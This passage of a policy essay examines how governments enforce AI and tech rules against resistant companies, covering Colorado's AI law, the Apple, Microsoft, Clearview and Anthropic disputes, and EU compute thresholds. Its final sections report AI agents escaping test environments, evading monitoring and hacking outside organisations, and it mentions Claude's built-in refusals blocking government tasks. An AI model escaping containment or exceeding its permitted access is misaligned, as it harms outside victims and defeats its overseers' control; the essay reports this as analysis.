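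xAI probably has little left to object to. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* excludes technology that answers questions in ordinary language if nobody markets or intends it for important decisions and its terms of use forbid that use. Grok could qualify as a general chatbot. Colorado did not give up on regulating chatbots, however. In the same session the legislature passed a separate law that requires their operators to estimate users' ages, protect teenagers and respond to signs of suicide risk, as the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* describes.

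The state adopted its rules on 19 November, and the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. If the 28 days run from that adoption, xAI has until 17 December to ask for an injunction. The period may start later, because the rules become final only 20 days after publication. No judge has ruled on any of xAI's claims, and the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) warns that the company might not file at all. The order does not say what happens if xAI doesn't file, so the parties would probably have to go back to the court to find out when enforcement can start.

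Colorado may therefore soon have a law in force that nobody can enforce, which would be an unusual test of whether companies comply without a threat. If the literal reading of the order is right, companies can't be penalized for failing to post notices in January. Those that post them anyway may do so out of a sense of obligation, because their customers expect it, or because they doubt that reading. Notices from lenders would be weak evidence of voluntary compliance, since federal law already requires lenders to explain refusals of credit, so notices from recruiting firms would be more informative.

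### What the lawsuit contributed

Most of the opposition to the law predated the lawsuit, which came shortly before the repeal. Polis signed the law in 2024 with "reservations" about its effect on innovation. In 2025 he, Weiser and four other leading Colorado Democrats pressed for a delay, and the legislature moved the starting date from February to June 2026. KUNC reports that xAI approvingly quoted their criticisms in its complaint.

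Work on the replacement also began before xAI sued. A working group that Polis convened in autumn 2025 published its proposal on 17 March 2026, over three weeks before the lawsuit. The National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the proposal as much narrower than the 2024 law, with a starting date of 1 January 2027 and 90 days for companies to correct violations. The bill that passed kept the date but shortened the correction period to 60 days. If fear of the lawsuit had shaped the bill, it should have been weaker than the proposal, but on this point it was stricter. The sponsor of both laws, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) that his first attempt had been "pretty aggressive" and perhaps ahead of its time.

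There is some evidence that the lawsuit helped get the law replaced. The legislature failed to agree on amendments in its regular session of 2025 and again in a special session that August, then succeeded within two weeks of the court order. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026) credits the lawsuit and the Justice Department with gutting the law, and Squire Patton Boggs attributed the effort to replace it partly to pressure from the Trump administration. But the legislators also faced two deadlines unrelated to the court, the end of their session on 13 May and the old law's start on 30 June. The order, if anything, made the second deadline less pressing.

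The order against enforcement was the clearest result of the lawsuit, but even that depended on the attorney general's cooperation. An attorney general who believed in the law could have opposed the request and made xAI prove its case, as California's did. The repeal would probably have happened without xAI, perhaps later or after another postponement. Australia's cartel regulator fell into the compliance trap when it lost political support by punishing conduct that business thought normal, whereas Colorado's regulator lacked that support before it had punished anyone.

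The xAI case is poor evidence that penalties fail against a developer that rejects a rule, because nobody threatened xAI with a particular fine and the rule changed before the company had to decide whether to obey it.

### When another government takes the developer's side

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the US Attorney General to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered inconsistent with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the state's penalties continue to apply unless Congress overrides the law or a court strikes it down. The Colorado case was the first in which the Justice Department tried to invalidate a state AI law.

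The record so far does not support the claim that a state cannot compel a developer that has federal backing. California's SB 53 and its training-data law both remain in force a year after the executive order, and New York's RAISE Act is about to take effect. Colorado passed two new AI laws after the Justice Department had joined the case against its old one. Repealing the old law did not end federal criticism, since a federal proposal in July still cited it, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

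Federal support lowers the chance that a fine survives in court, and it may discourage a state official from seeking one. It also makes waiting more valuable, because the duty is more likely to disappear. In the earlier example of a €1 million daily fine, a 20% chance that the duty would disappear justified ten days of refusal. If a friendly government raised that chance to 60%, the developer could justify thirty. A large enough daily fine would still eventually make the developer comply, but the fines could total three times as much by then. Federal support makes little difference when the penalty is as small as California's.

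Federal support may also be unreliable. The same administration that attacks state laws has pressed developers to submit their models for federal review, so a company that rejects all oversight has only partial federal support. A later administration could also drop the cases. A developer that had broken a state law relying only on a supportive speech from Washington would then have no defence, whereas companies in Colorado can rely on a court order.

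Weiser's department, the regulator, had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted to the new law. In a U.S. Chamber of Commerce letter, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected that such a statement does not bind anyone later and gives businesses nothing firm to plan around. He asked the department to wait at least a year before applying the duties or to write its promise into the rules.

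### Correction and delay

Legislatures and regulators make mistakes, and a company with money at stake has good reason to find them. After a hearing, the federal court in Minnesota found that the freight rates did not cover the railways' costs. Nobody would have established this if the company had obeyed for fear of jail. A lawsuit also turns a vague complaint of overreach into a claim a judge can rule on. Research on fair hearings suggests that a company that loses may then accept the rule more readily, although that research mostly concerns individuals.

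Colorado's case hasn't corrected anything of this kind, because the law was gone before any judge considered the claims. Another state that wants to ban algorithmic discrimination still doesn't know whether the Constitution allows it, or whether dropping the exemption for diversity would be enough to make a ban constitutional.

The main argument against these lawsuits is that a company can profit from one it expects to lose. If complying with a duty costs $50 million a year and a court suspends it for two years, the developer saves $100 million for perhaps a few million dollars in lawyers' fees. An amoral calculator would sue as readily as a company with a sincere objection, so the regulator learns little about the developer's motives from the lawsuit. During the delay, the people the rule was meant to protect go without its protection. After the Colorado order, the Center for Democracy &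 Technology, an advocacy group in Washington, regretted that officials had "once again" put off protecting residents from harmful AI decisions (Colorado Politics, *Colorado's unprecedented AI law can't be enforced yet, judge rules*, 2026).

Court challenges helped American coal mine operators avoid paying penalties before 1977. An operator could contest a penalty through the agency's own procedure and then demand a new trial in federal court. Judges were reluctant to schedule the trials, and government lawyers were reluctant to bring the cases, so penalties went unpaid. In 1972, a mine dam at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, broke and killed 125 people. The government had already assessed more than $1.5 million in penalties against the mine and collected none of it. Congress responded by making penalties mandatory, abolishing the second trial and letting the government go to court to collect.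 The Supreme Court relied on this history when it refused to let Thunder Basin sue first.

Courts can reduce what a company gains from delay while still hearing its challenge. They can decide quickly, or suspend only the part of a rule that would do irreparable harm. If a rule requires a developer to hand over model weights for inspection, for example, a court might suspend the inspection but not the paperwork. Courts can also refuse to promise immunity from fines during the case, so that a company that loses owes them for the whole period. This deters weak challenges, but it also deters cautious companies with strong ones. If the fines are large enough, companies face the same problem as the Minnesota railways, for which challenging the law was too great a financial risk.

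A company can also obey a rule while it sues. In an earlier case that the justices distinguished from Thunder Basin's, drug manufacturers challenged federal regulations without asking for them to be suspended during the lawsuit. A developer that did this would gain nothing from delay, which makes its objection more credible. Obeying would be a much greater sacrifice if the rule required handing over model weights than if it required a notice on a website.

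## Companies that held out after being sanctioned

Colorado replaced its law before xAI had to choose between obeying it and paying a penalty. Apple, Microsoft, Clearview AI and Anthropic did face that choice, and each kept refusing a government's demand for a time after the government punished it. Apple and Microsoft eventually changed their products, at least in part. Clearview has changed almost nothing in Europe, and Anthropic has kept the limits that lost it the Pentagon's business.

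### Apple and the Dutch dating apps

In August 2021 the Dutch competition regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), decided that Apple was abusing its dominant position. Apple made dating apps take payments through its own system and charged a commission of up to 30%. The ACM ordered it to let these apps use other payment providers or send customers elsewhere to pay. Apple said this would put users' privacy and security at risk and went to court, but a Rotterdam judge let the main part of the order stand. From 15 January 2022, Apple would owe €5 million for each week it did not comply, up to €50 million.

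On the day of the deadline, Apple announced that dating apps could apply to use other payment methods. The ACM rejected its terms because developers could do little more than register interest, and had to choose between an outside payment provider and a link to their own website. Apple then published fuller terms, which required developers to submit a separate version of their app for Dutch users. The ACM called that unreasonable too, and by the end of March Apple owed the full €50 million.

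Each weekly penalty equaled about eight minutes of Apple's worldwide revenue. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in February that Apple seemed to prefer paying the fines to complying.

Apple offered better terms the day before the last penalty fell due, and the ACM accepted a version of them in June. Apple dropped its requirement for a separate app and let developers offer both its own payment system and an outside one. But it still charged a 27% commission on payments it no longer handled, so developers who switched saved almost nothing after paying their new payment provider.

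The weekly penalty can't explain well why Apple obeyed when it did, because by then obeying could save it only €5 million more. But the ACM had warned that a second order might carry higher penalties, and that same week EU negotiators had agreed on the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines on large platforms of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Apple never accepted that the ACM was right. It lost again in the Rotterdam court in June 2025 and said it would appeal.

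Apple faced a similar demand under the new law in April 2025, when the European Commission fined it €500 million for restricting how developers could tell customers about cheaper offers outside the App Store. The Commission gave it 60 days to stop, after which it risked periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or roughly $50 million a day. Apple changed its terms on the last day. When it appealed in July, it said that the Commission was dictating how it ran its store and that it had made the changes to avoid daily fines. It again kept a charge on outside sales, through new fees that could total up to 20%.

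This is the clearest admission in the four disputes that a growing penalty changed a company's behavior. The threatened daily charge was about sixty times the Dutch one, with no total cap. But the demand also covered a much larger market, so the size of the penalty was not the only difference.

### Microsoft and the European Commission

In March 2004 the European Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominance by withholding technical information that rivals needed to make their server software work properly with Windows, and by bundling its media player with Windows. It fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered the company to disclose the information on reasonable terms and to offer a version of Windows without the player.

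Microsoft objected that the order forced it to give competitors valuable trade secrets and licences to its intellectual property. It paid the fine and asked the EU's lower court to suspend the other requirements, but the court's president refused in December 2004.

Microsoft then complied with the exact terms of the order on the media player. It released Windows XP N, which lacked the player and cost the same as the full version, and almost no computer maker bought it. The Commission was partly responsible for this failure because its order had not required a lower price.

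Microsoft took much longer to comply with the order on technical information. In November 2005 the Commission threatened a penalty of up to €2 million a day. Microsoft offered rivals access to some of its source code, which the Commission had not asked for, and complained that nobody had told it clearly what the documentation should contain. In July 2006 the Commission charged it €280.5 million, or €1.5 million for each day since mid-December, and raised the threat to €3 million a day. The €1.5 million daily penalty was about a twentieth of Microsoft's profit at the time, which was about $35 million a day.

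After the penalty of July 2006, the dispute shifted from the quality of the documentation to its price. Microsoft had wanted royalties of several percent of a rival's sales, but it cut its rates in May 2007 after the Commission formally objected. On 17 September 2007 the court upheld almost all of the 2004 decision. Five weeks later Microsoft agreed to supply the information for a single payment of €10,000, license its patents for 0.4% of sales, and give up its right to appeal.

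In February 2008 the Commission fined Microsoft another €899 million for the period in which its prices had been too high. A court later reduced this to €860 million, bringing the company's total fines to about €1.6 billion.

Microsoft gave way in stages as the penalty grew, which fits the theory of periodic penalties. But it made its last and largest concession after the court ruling. Until then, it had a chance of escaping the duty and getting its money back, and it could afford a fine of a twentieth of its daily profits to keep that chance open. The ruling removed that reason for paying. One of the two pressures alone might have been enough, but we can't tell which from this dispute.

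Microsoft later became more cooperative. In 2009 it settled another case by promising to offer European users a choice of web browsers. In 2013 the Commission fined it €561 million because some 15 million users had not been offered that choice. Microsoft apologised and blamed a technical error.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, copies photographs of faces from websites and social media into a database that its customers, mostly police forces, can use to identify a stranger from a picture. The people photographed have not consented, and privacy regulators in five European countries have fined the company.

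| Country | Date | Fine | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid, according to noyb |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Under appeal |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid, according to noyb |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, then €5.2 million more in 2023 for continued disobedience | Unpaid, according to noyb |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for continued disobedience | Unpaid, according to noyb |

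The Austrian privacy group noyb puts Clearview AI's unpaid fines outside Britain at more than $100 million, according to Briefly's *Clearview AI faces criminal heat for ignoring EU data fines*. noyb opposes the company, but no regulator seems to have announced collecting any of the money.

Clearview disputes the Dutch regulator's authority over it. According to Fortune (2024), the company says it has no business in the EU and told the regulator that it served only intelligence and investigation agencies outside the EU. The regulator considered this irrelevant. *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, a summary from the EDPB, the board that coordinates EU privacy regulators, records the Dutch regulator's finding that Clearview had no legal basis for processing the data of people in the Netherlands.

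Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch fine "unlawful, devoid of due process" and unenforceable, according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). Its unenforceability has so far mattered most, because American courts have traditionally refused to collect other countries' fines and Clearview keeps its money in the United States. Clearview did not file an objection in the Netherlands and so lost its right to appeal, according to JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024). France added a charge of €100,000 a day, which came to €5.2 million, but this only increased a debt that nobody could collect.

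noyb has tried to reach the managers instead. In October 2025 it filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its executives, who could face jail, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). PPC Land describes this as a significant change of strategy. A manager who can't travel to Europe without fearing arrest has a personal reason to care about European law, even if the company has none.

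In Britain, Clearview has fought through the courts. A tribunal ruled in October 2023 that its activities fell within the territorial reach of British privacy law but outside the law's subject matter, so the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had no power to fine it (11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*). Clearview had argued that its customers were foreign police and government agencies. By the regulator's own account, a higher tribunal reversed the decision in October 2025 (ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). The higher tribunal held that serving such customers did not take Clearview outside the law, and that its work related to monitoring the behaviour of British residents.

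The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, explains that the whole appeal fails if the judges find that Clearview itself monitors people in Britain. Otherwise, they must decide how far having foreign states as customers protects the company. Privacy International, a charity supporting the regulator, argues that only governments can claim that protection. If Clearview loses, the case returns to the first tribunal. More than four years after the fine, that tribunal has yet to decide whether the company broke the law.

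According to Burt's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (2026), Clearview also told the judges that deleting the data as ordered would end its business. This claim may be self-serving, but it is plausible if the company can't tell which faces in its database belong to British residents. Canadian judges have not accepted its objection either. In February 2026 British Columbia's highest court upheld an order against Clearview, and BLG, in *Beyond BC* (2026), takes the ruling to mean that provincial law can apply even to a company that has stopped doing business there.

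These rulings have not made Clearview delete its European photographs. The Dutch regulator counted more than 30 billion images in 2024, and a year later Clearview claimed to have over 60 billion.

American courts have had more effect, because they can reach Clearview's assets. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit in Illinois by agreeing to stop selling database access to most private companies in the United States. In a separate class action, it could not afford a large cash payment, so it offered the people in its database a 23% stake in the company, similar to Coffee's equity fine. A federal appeals court threw out that deal in 2026, partly because it gave people outside a few states only "meager" benefits, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*. Clearview still objected to the claims in Illinois, but it changed its business there and offered to pay.

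### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began over the contract terms for Claude, the company's AI model. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which describes the dispute in detail.

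On 24 February 2026 the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a company from its purchases, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

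On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. In early March Hegseth's department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, one specific to the department and the other the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic sued on 9 March, challenging the designation under the first law in San Francisco and under the second in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

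The government argued that elected officials and military commanders must decide how the armed forces use lawful tools, and that existing law already limited surveillance and weapons. Hegseth had told the department in January to put the "any lawful use" clause into all its AI contracts, and he said that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for the two prohibited purposes.

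The department also had a practical argument, since a large AI model is hard to inspect and its supplier shapes its behaviour in training. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, warned in a memorandum that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. He said that Anthropic had wanted the department to call it in real time to request exceptions to the limits, and that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation. He also objected that Anthropic had used the negotiations for publicity. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but saw a danger in any supplier of essential AI reserving control over lawful military uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

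Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. It accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help the department move to another supplier. It said it had no way to view, change or switch off a model once the department had installed it. Anthropic's two limits had been in force for about two years, and in that time the government had given it a high security clearance and praised its work. The company thought the designation, which Congress had created with saboteurs in mind, was a punishment for speaking publicly.

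Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco mostly agreed with Anthropic. She suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for protected speech, denied the company a fair process, and went beyond the law on supply chain risks. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin found the threats hard to reconcile because Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a danger. On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

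The D.C. Circuit took the opposite view of the second law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during an armed conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the government reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and covered by the contract (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, but held that the law concerns a supplier's conduct, not its motives.

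The majority gave more weight than Lin did to Claude's past refusals. It noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin had considered one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had fixed the problem. The majority also thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had sharply criticized Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

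Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It said the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no question of wide significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed several panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

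For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order barring contractors from any dealings with Anthropic.

Anthropic has still not dropped either limit, although it told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries, and one partner had replaced Claude in a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic also says the designation damaged its reputation ahead of its initial public offering, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

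The sanction was a loss of business, so the case is only limited evidence about regulatory penalties. No law required Anthropic to drop its limits, and the department was always free to buy from someone else. A company fined for breaking a law has less room to say that it merely declined a deal.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic could have ended the sanction by giving in. The government told Lin that it feared the company might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said, and she read this as a concession that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have been enough. A company has little reason to yield if the penalty will continue anyway. The D.C. Circuit read the dispute as being about a contract term, which makes it more plausible that accepting the term would have ended the sanction.

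The case shows that at least one AI developer would risk billions of dollars to keep two restrictions it considered essential. But Anthropic had a fair chance of winning in court when it took that risk, and it obtained an injunction within a month. It had also agreed to drop most of its other restrictions when only the contract was at stake.

### What differed between the disputes

| | Apple, Netherlands | Microsoft, EU | Clearview, Europe | Anthropic, United States |
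|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets within the government's reach | Yes | Yes | Almost none | Yes, but the government withheld business instead of collecting money |
| Dependence on the market | Small for the Netherlands, large for the EU | Large | None, by its own account | Moderate, since most customers were private |
| Cost of yielding | Low in one country, higher if others copied the order | Trade secrets and an advantage in server software | Possibly the whole business | Two limits it called essential to its purpose |
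| Reputation gained by refusing | Little | Little | Probably little | Considerable |
| Did the penalty keep growing? | Yes, up to €50 million | Yes, for almost two years | In France, but without being collected | No fine, but a lasting exclusion |
| What the company did | Changed its terms, kept a commission | Complied after losing in court | Kept its European data | Kept both limits |

The government's ability to reach a company's assets seems to matter most. Apple changed its terms after trivial Dutch penalties, while Clearview held out against fines that add up to a large part of its value, which investors put at about $225 million in early 2024. A fine works only if the company expects to pay it, and making the fine higher or charging it daily doesn't make collection any likelier. Clearview's conduct in Illinois supports this, because it acted differently there even though the company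 and its general outlook were the same.

When a regulator cannot collect a fine, a ban can take its place only if the company would lose something by leaving the market. The Dutch regulator warned Dutch organisations not to use Clearview, but Clearview lost little from this if it had no customers there. Apple and Microsoft could not leave the EU without giving up a large part of their sales.

Even when a government can collect a penalty, a company can still hold out if complying would hurt it more. Apple and Microsoft could find compromises on price, and both tried to keep as much income as the regulators would allow. Clearview says it can't survive deleting the data. If that is true, it has no reason to comply to avoid any fine that wouldn't bankrupt it. Anthropic had agreed to many changes but would not give up the last two restrictions for the contract.

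Refusing also improved Anthropic's standing with some people. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians supported it in court. Apple and Microsoft, by contrast, had rivals and customers who wanted the regulators to win. In the earlier formula, the reputational damage from disobeying was therefore smaller for Anthropic than for Apple or Microsoft, and may have been negative. An AI developer whose staff and customers share its objection to a rule could be in the same position as Anthropic.

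The evidence on penalties that grow over time comes mainly from Apple and Microsoft. Both made concessions while the penalties were accruing or about to start, but neither immediately conceded everything the regulator wanted. Because the Dutch penalty was capped, Apple knew in advance the most that defiance would cost under that order. Microsoft faced no cap and ended up owing over thirty times as much.

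These four cases don't show how often penalties fail. Famous disputes are a biased sample, because a company that obeys after the first warning letter rarely makes the news. Few of the Australian cartel cases that Parker studied were fought in court. Large companies and dramatic refusals also attract more attention than small ones. The bias may also work in the other direction, since companies that successfully hide their disobedience don't appear in lists of disputes. The four cases also differ in so many ways that they can't establish how much any one condition contributed.

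None of the four cases also has the combination that matters most for the European rules on AI, which is a company with large European assets and sales that refused on principle, won admiration for it, and faced a collectable penalty that kept growing. Apple and Microsoft had the assets and faced such a penalty, but they were mainly defending income. Anthropic refused on principle and won admiration for it, but its dispute was with a customer, not a regulator.

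## Enforcing compute thresholds and reporting duties

Apple's payment terms were public and Clearview boasted about the size of its database, so regulators could easily tell that neither company had obeyed. But most AI rules apply to things that happen inside a company. The developer knows how much computation it used, what its agents did during a test and which results worried its staff, while the regulator mostly relies on what the developer reports. Even a large fine does little to deter a company that expects nobody to notice a breach.

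| Duty | How an outsider might notice a breach | What only the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of a model above 10^25 operations | Estimates from the model's size or the company's chips | The number of operations |
| Publish a document, such as a training-data summary | The document is not on the company's website | Whether a published document is complete and true |
| Report an incident | A victim, an employee or a journalist speaks up | Whether anything happened, if it harmed nobody outside |
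| Answer a request for information | The deadline passes without a reply | What the reply leaves out |
| Give inspectors access to a model | The inspectors cannot get in | What the model did before they arrived |

### How the EU presumption works

Under the AI Act, 10^25 operations is the threshold for presuming systemic risk. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, so the duty usually begins before the model exists. The Commission explains that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

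The total includes computation spent on the main training run, on fine-tuning and on generating artificial training data, but not on running the finished model for customers. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let a provider choose how to estimate the total, provided it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. One method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the share of that speed they reached. Ten thousand chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second each, running at 40% of that speed, perform 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

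The same guidelines set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for deciding which language models count as general-purpose, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Guidelines do not bind the courts, so a company could challenge that threshold more easily than the one in the Act.

A provider above 10^25 can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it has to prove this. If the Commission rejects its arguments, the model stays in the systemic-risk class. The company in the earlier example, with a model at 3 × 10^25, believes that computation does not indicate danger, but that general objection would not succeed here. It would have to show that its own model is weaker than the training suggests, perhaps with test results far below those of the leading models.

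The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. It considers the model's size, training data, number of users and capabilities, including autonomy and tool use. The process can start with an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel can issue an alert by simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. After six months, the provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment.

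### Checking the number

No regulator can yet independently check a developer's compute total. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the figure and supporting documents from the provider, but not from the cloud company that rented out the chips. Inspectors can also request the model's weights and source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and any access the company's own employees have, according to the procedural rules reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

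An inspector can tell from a model's weights how large it is, but not how much data the developer trained it on. For a standard language model, the main training run takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of data. A model with 200 billion parameters would therefore pass 10^25 operations after about eight trillion tokens, and an inspector who knew only the number of parameters could not tell whether it had.

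Outsiders can also roughly estimate training compute from the number of chips a company owns or rents. If the ten thousand chips had reached 30% of their top speed instead of 40%, the same 29 days would have produced 7.5 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of two is enough to expose a company that conceals a model at 10^26, but it cannot show whether a company at 1.1 × 10^25 has crossed the threshold. That company could even be making an honest mistake within the 30% margin. The leading developers are far enough above the threshold that nobody doubts they have crossed it.

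The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. This helps a little, because a competitor or employee who knows a model belongs on the list can see if it is missing. SB 53 seems to have no equivalent, and a company decides for itself whether it has crossed California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

A developer can lawfully avoid the extra duties by training less. They apply above 10^25 floating-point operations, so a company that would lose time or secrets by crossing that threshold may prefer a slightly weaker model, especially if better algorithms make up some of the difference. French firms cluster just below 50 employees for a similar reason, since many labour rules begin there. This suits a developer that rejects the rule, because it neither submits nor breaks the law. The rule has arguably done its job if the smaller model is less dangerous. If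 the model is just as dangerous, the company has followed the letter of the rule but defeated its purpose, and no fine applies unless the Commission first designates the model.

### Whether computation is the right measure

The usual objection to compute thresholds is that computation is a poor proxy for risk, and better algorithms make it a worse one every year. Thresholds also don't measure how well a developer contains and monitors its models. Two companies could train the same model, and only one of them might let it reach the internet. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. These incidents happened partly because agents could leave their test environments and monitoring failed to stop them.

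The reply is that a threshold decides only who has to look for risks. The summer's record supports using one for that purpose fairly well. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, listed loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico, an Italian news site. All four developers train very large models, and a compute threshold would have identified them in advance. But large companies also run more tests and attract more attention, so similar incidents at smaller developers may be unknown.

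A capability test would measure danger more directly than a compute threshold, but the developer would run most of the tests itself and could run them badly. A company therefore has more reason to reject a compute threshold, but would find it harder to hide a breach. A regulator facing a hostile company probably gains more from a rule whose breaches are easy to detect than from one that tracks danger closely, since it can only penalize breaches it discovers. The European Commission describes the 10^25 threshold as "currently under review". Raising it would remove the most justified complaints, which concern mediocre models, and the AI Office would lose little as long as the strongest models stayed above the threshold.

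### Missing documents, thin answers and silence

The public can check whether a developer has published a required document. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported on a search for the training-data summaries that the AI Act requires. The researchers found five to assess and graded them against a framework adapted from quality management in software development. Four passed, including one from Hugging Face and one for Apertus, a Swiss open model whose summary scored highest. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none, although xAI filed a summary for Grok 4.5 in July. Small teams had prepared their summaries without trouble, so the burden is unlikely to explain why the richest companies had not published theirs.

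Even a missing summary is not always a breach, because providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to publish one. The Commission's guidelines also treat later versions built from the same large training run as the same model. A company could release a product under a new name and claim the 2027 deadline, and outsiders may not know which training run it came from.

Answers with little detail are harder to punish, because someone has to decide how much detail the law requires. A fixed form like the Commission's template helps, because some omissions appear as empty boxes. The template also allowed Blankvoort and colleagues to grade the summaries. But nobody can tell from a completed box alone whether its list of sources leaves any out.

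An incident that a company keeps to itself may leave nothing for an outsider to find. The attack on Hugging Face was an exception because the victim was another company with its own engineers. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of that attack under the AI Act. Incidents inside a developer's own network have no outside victim. California's attorney general says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. Members of the Scientific Panel told Virkkunen in October that weak security and safety practices at the leading labs raised concern that many incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). California keeps the reports confidential, so a victim could not look up whether the developer had filed one.

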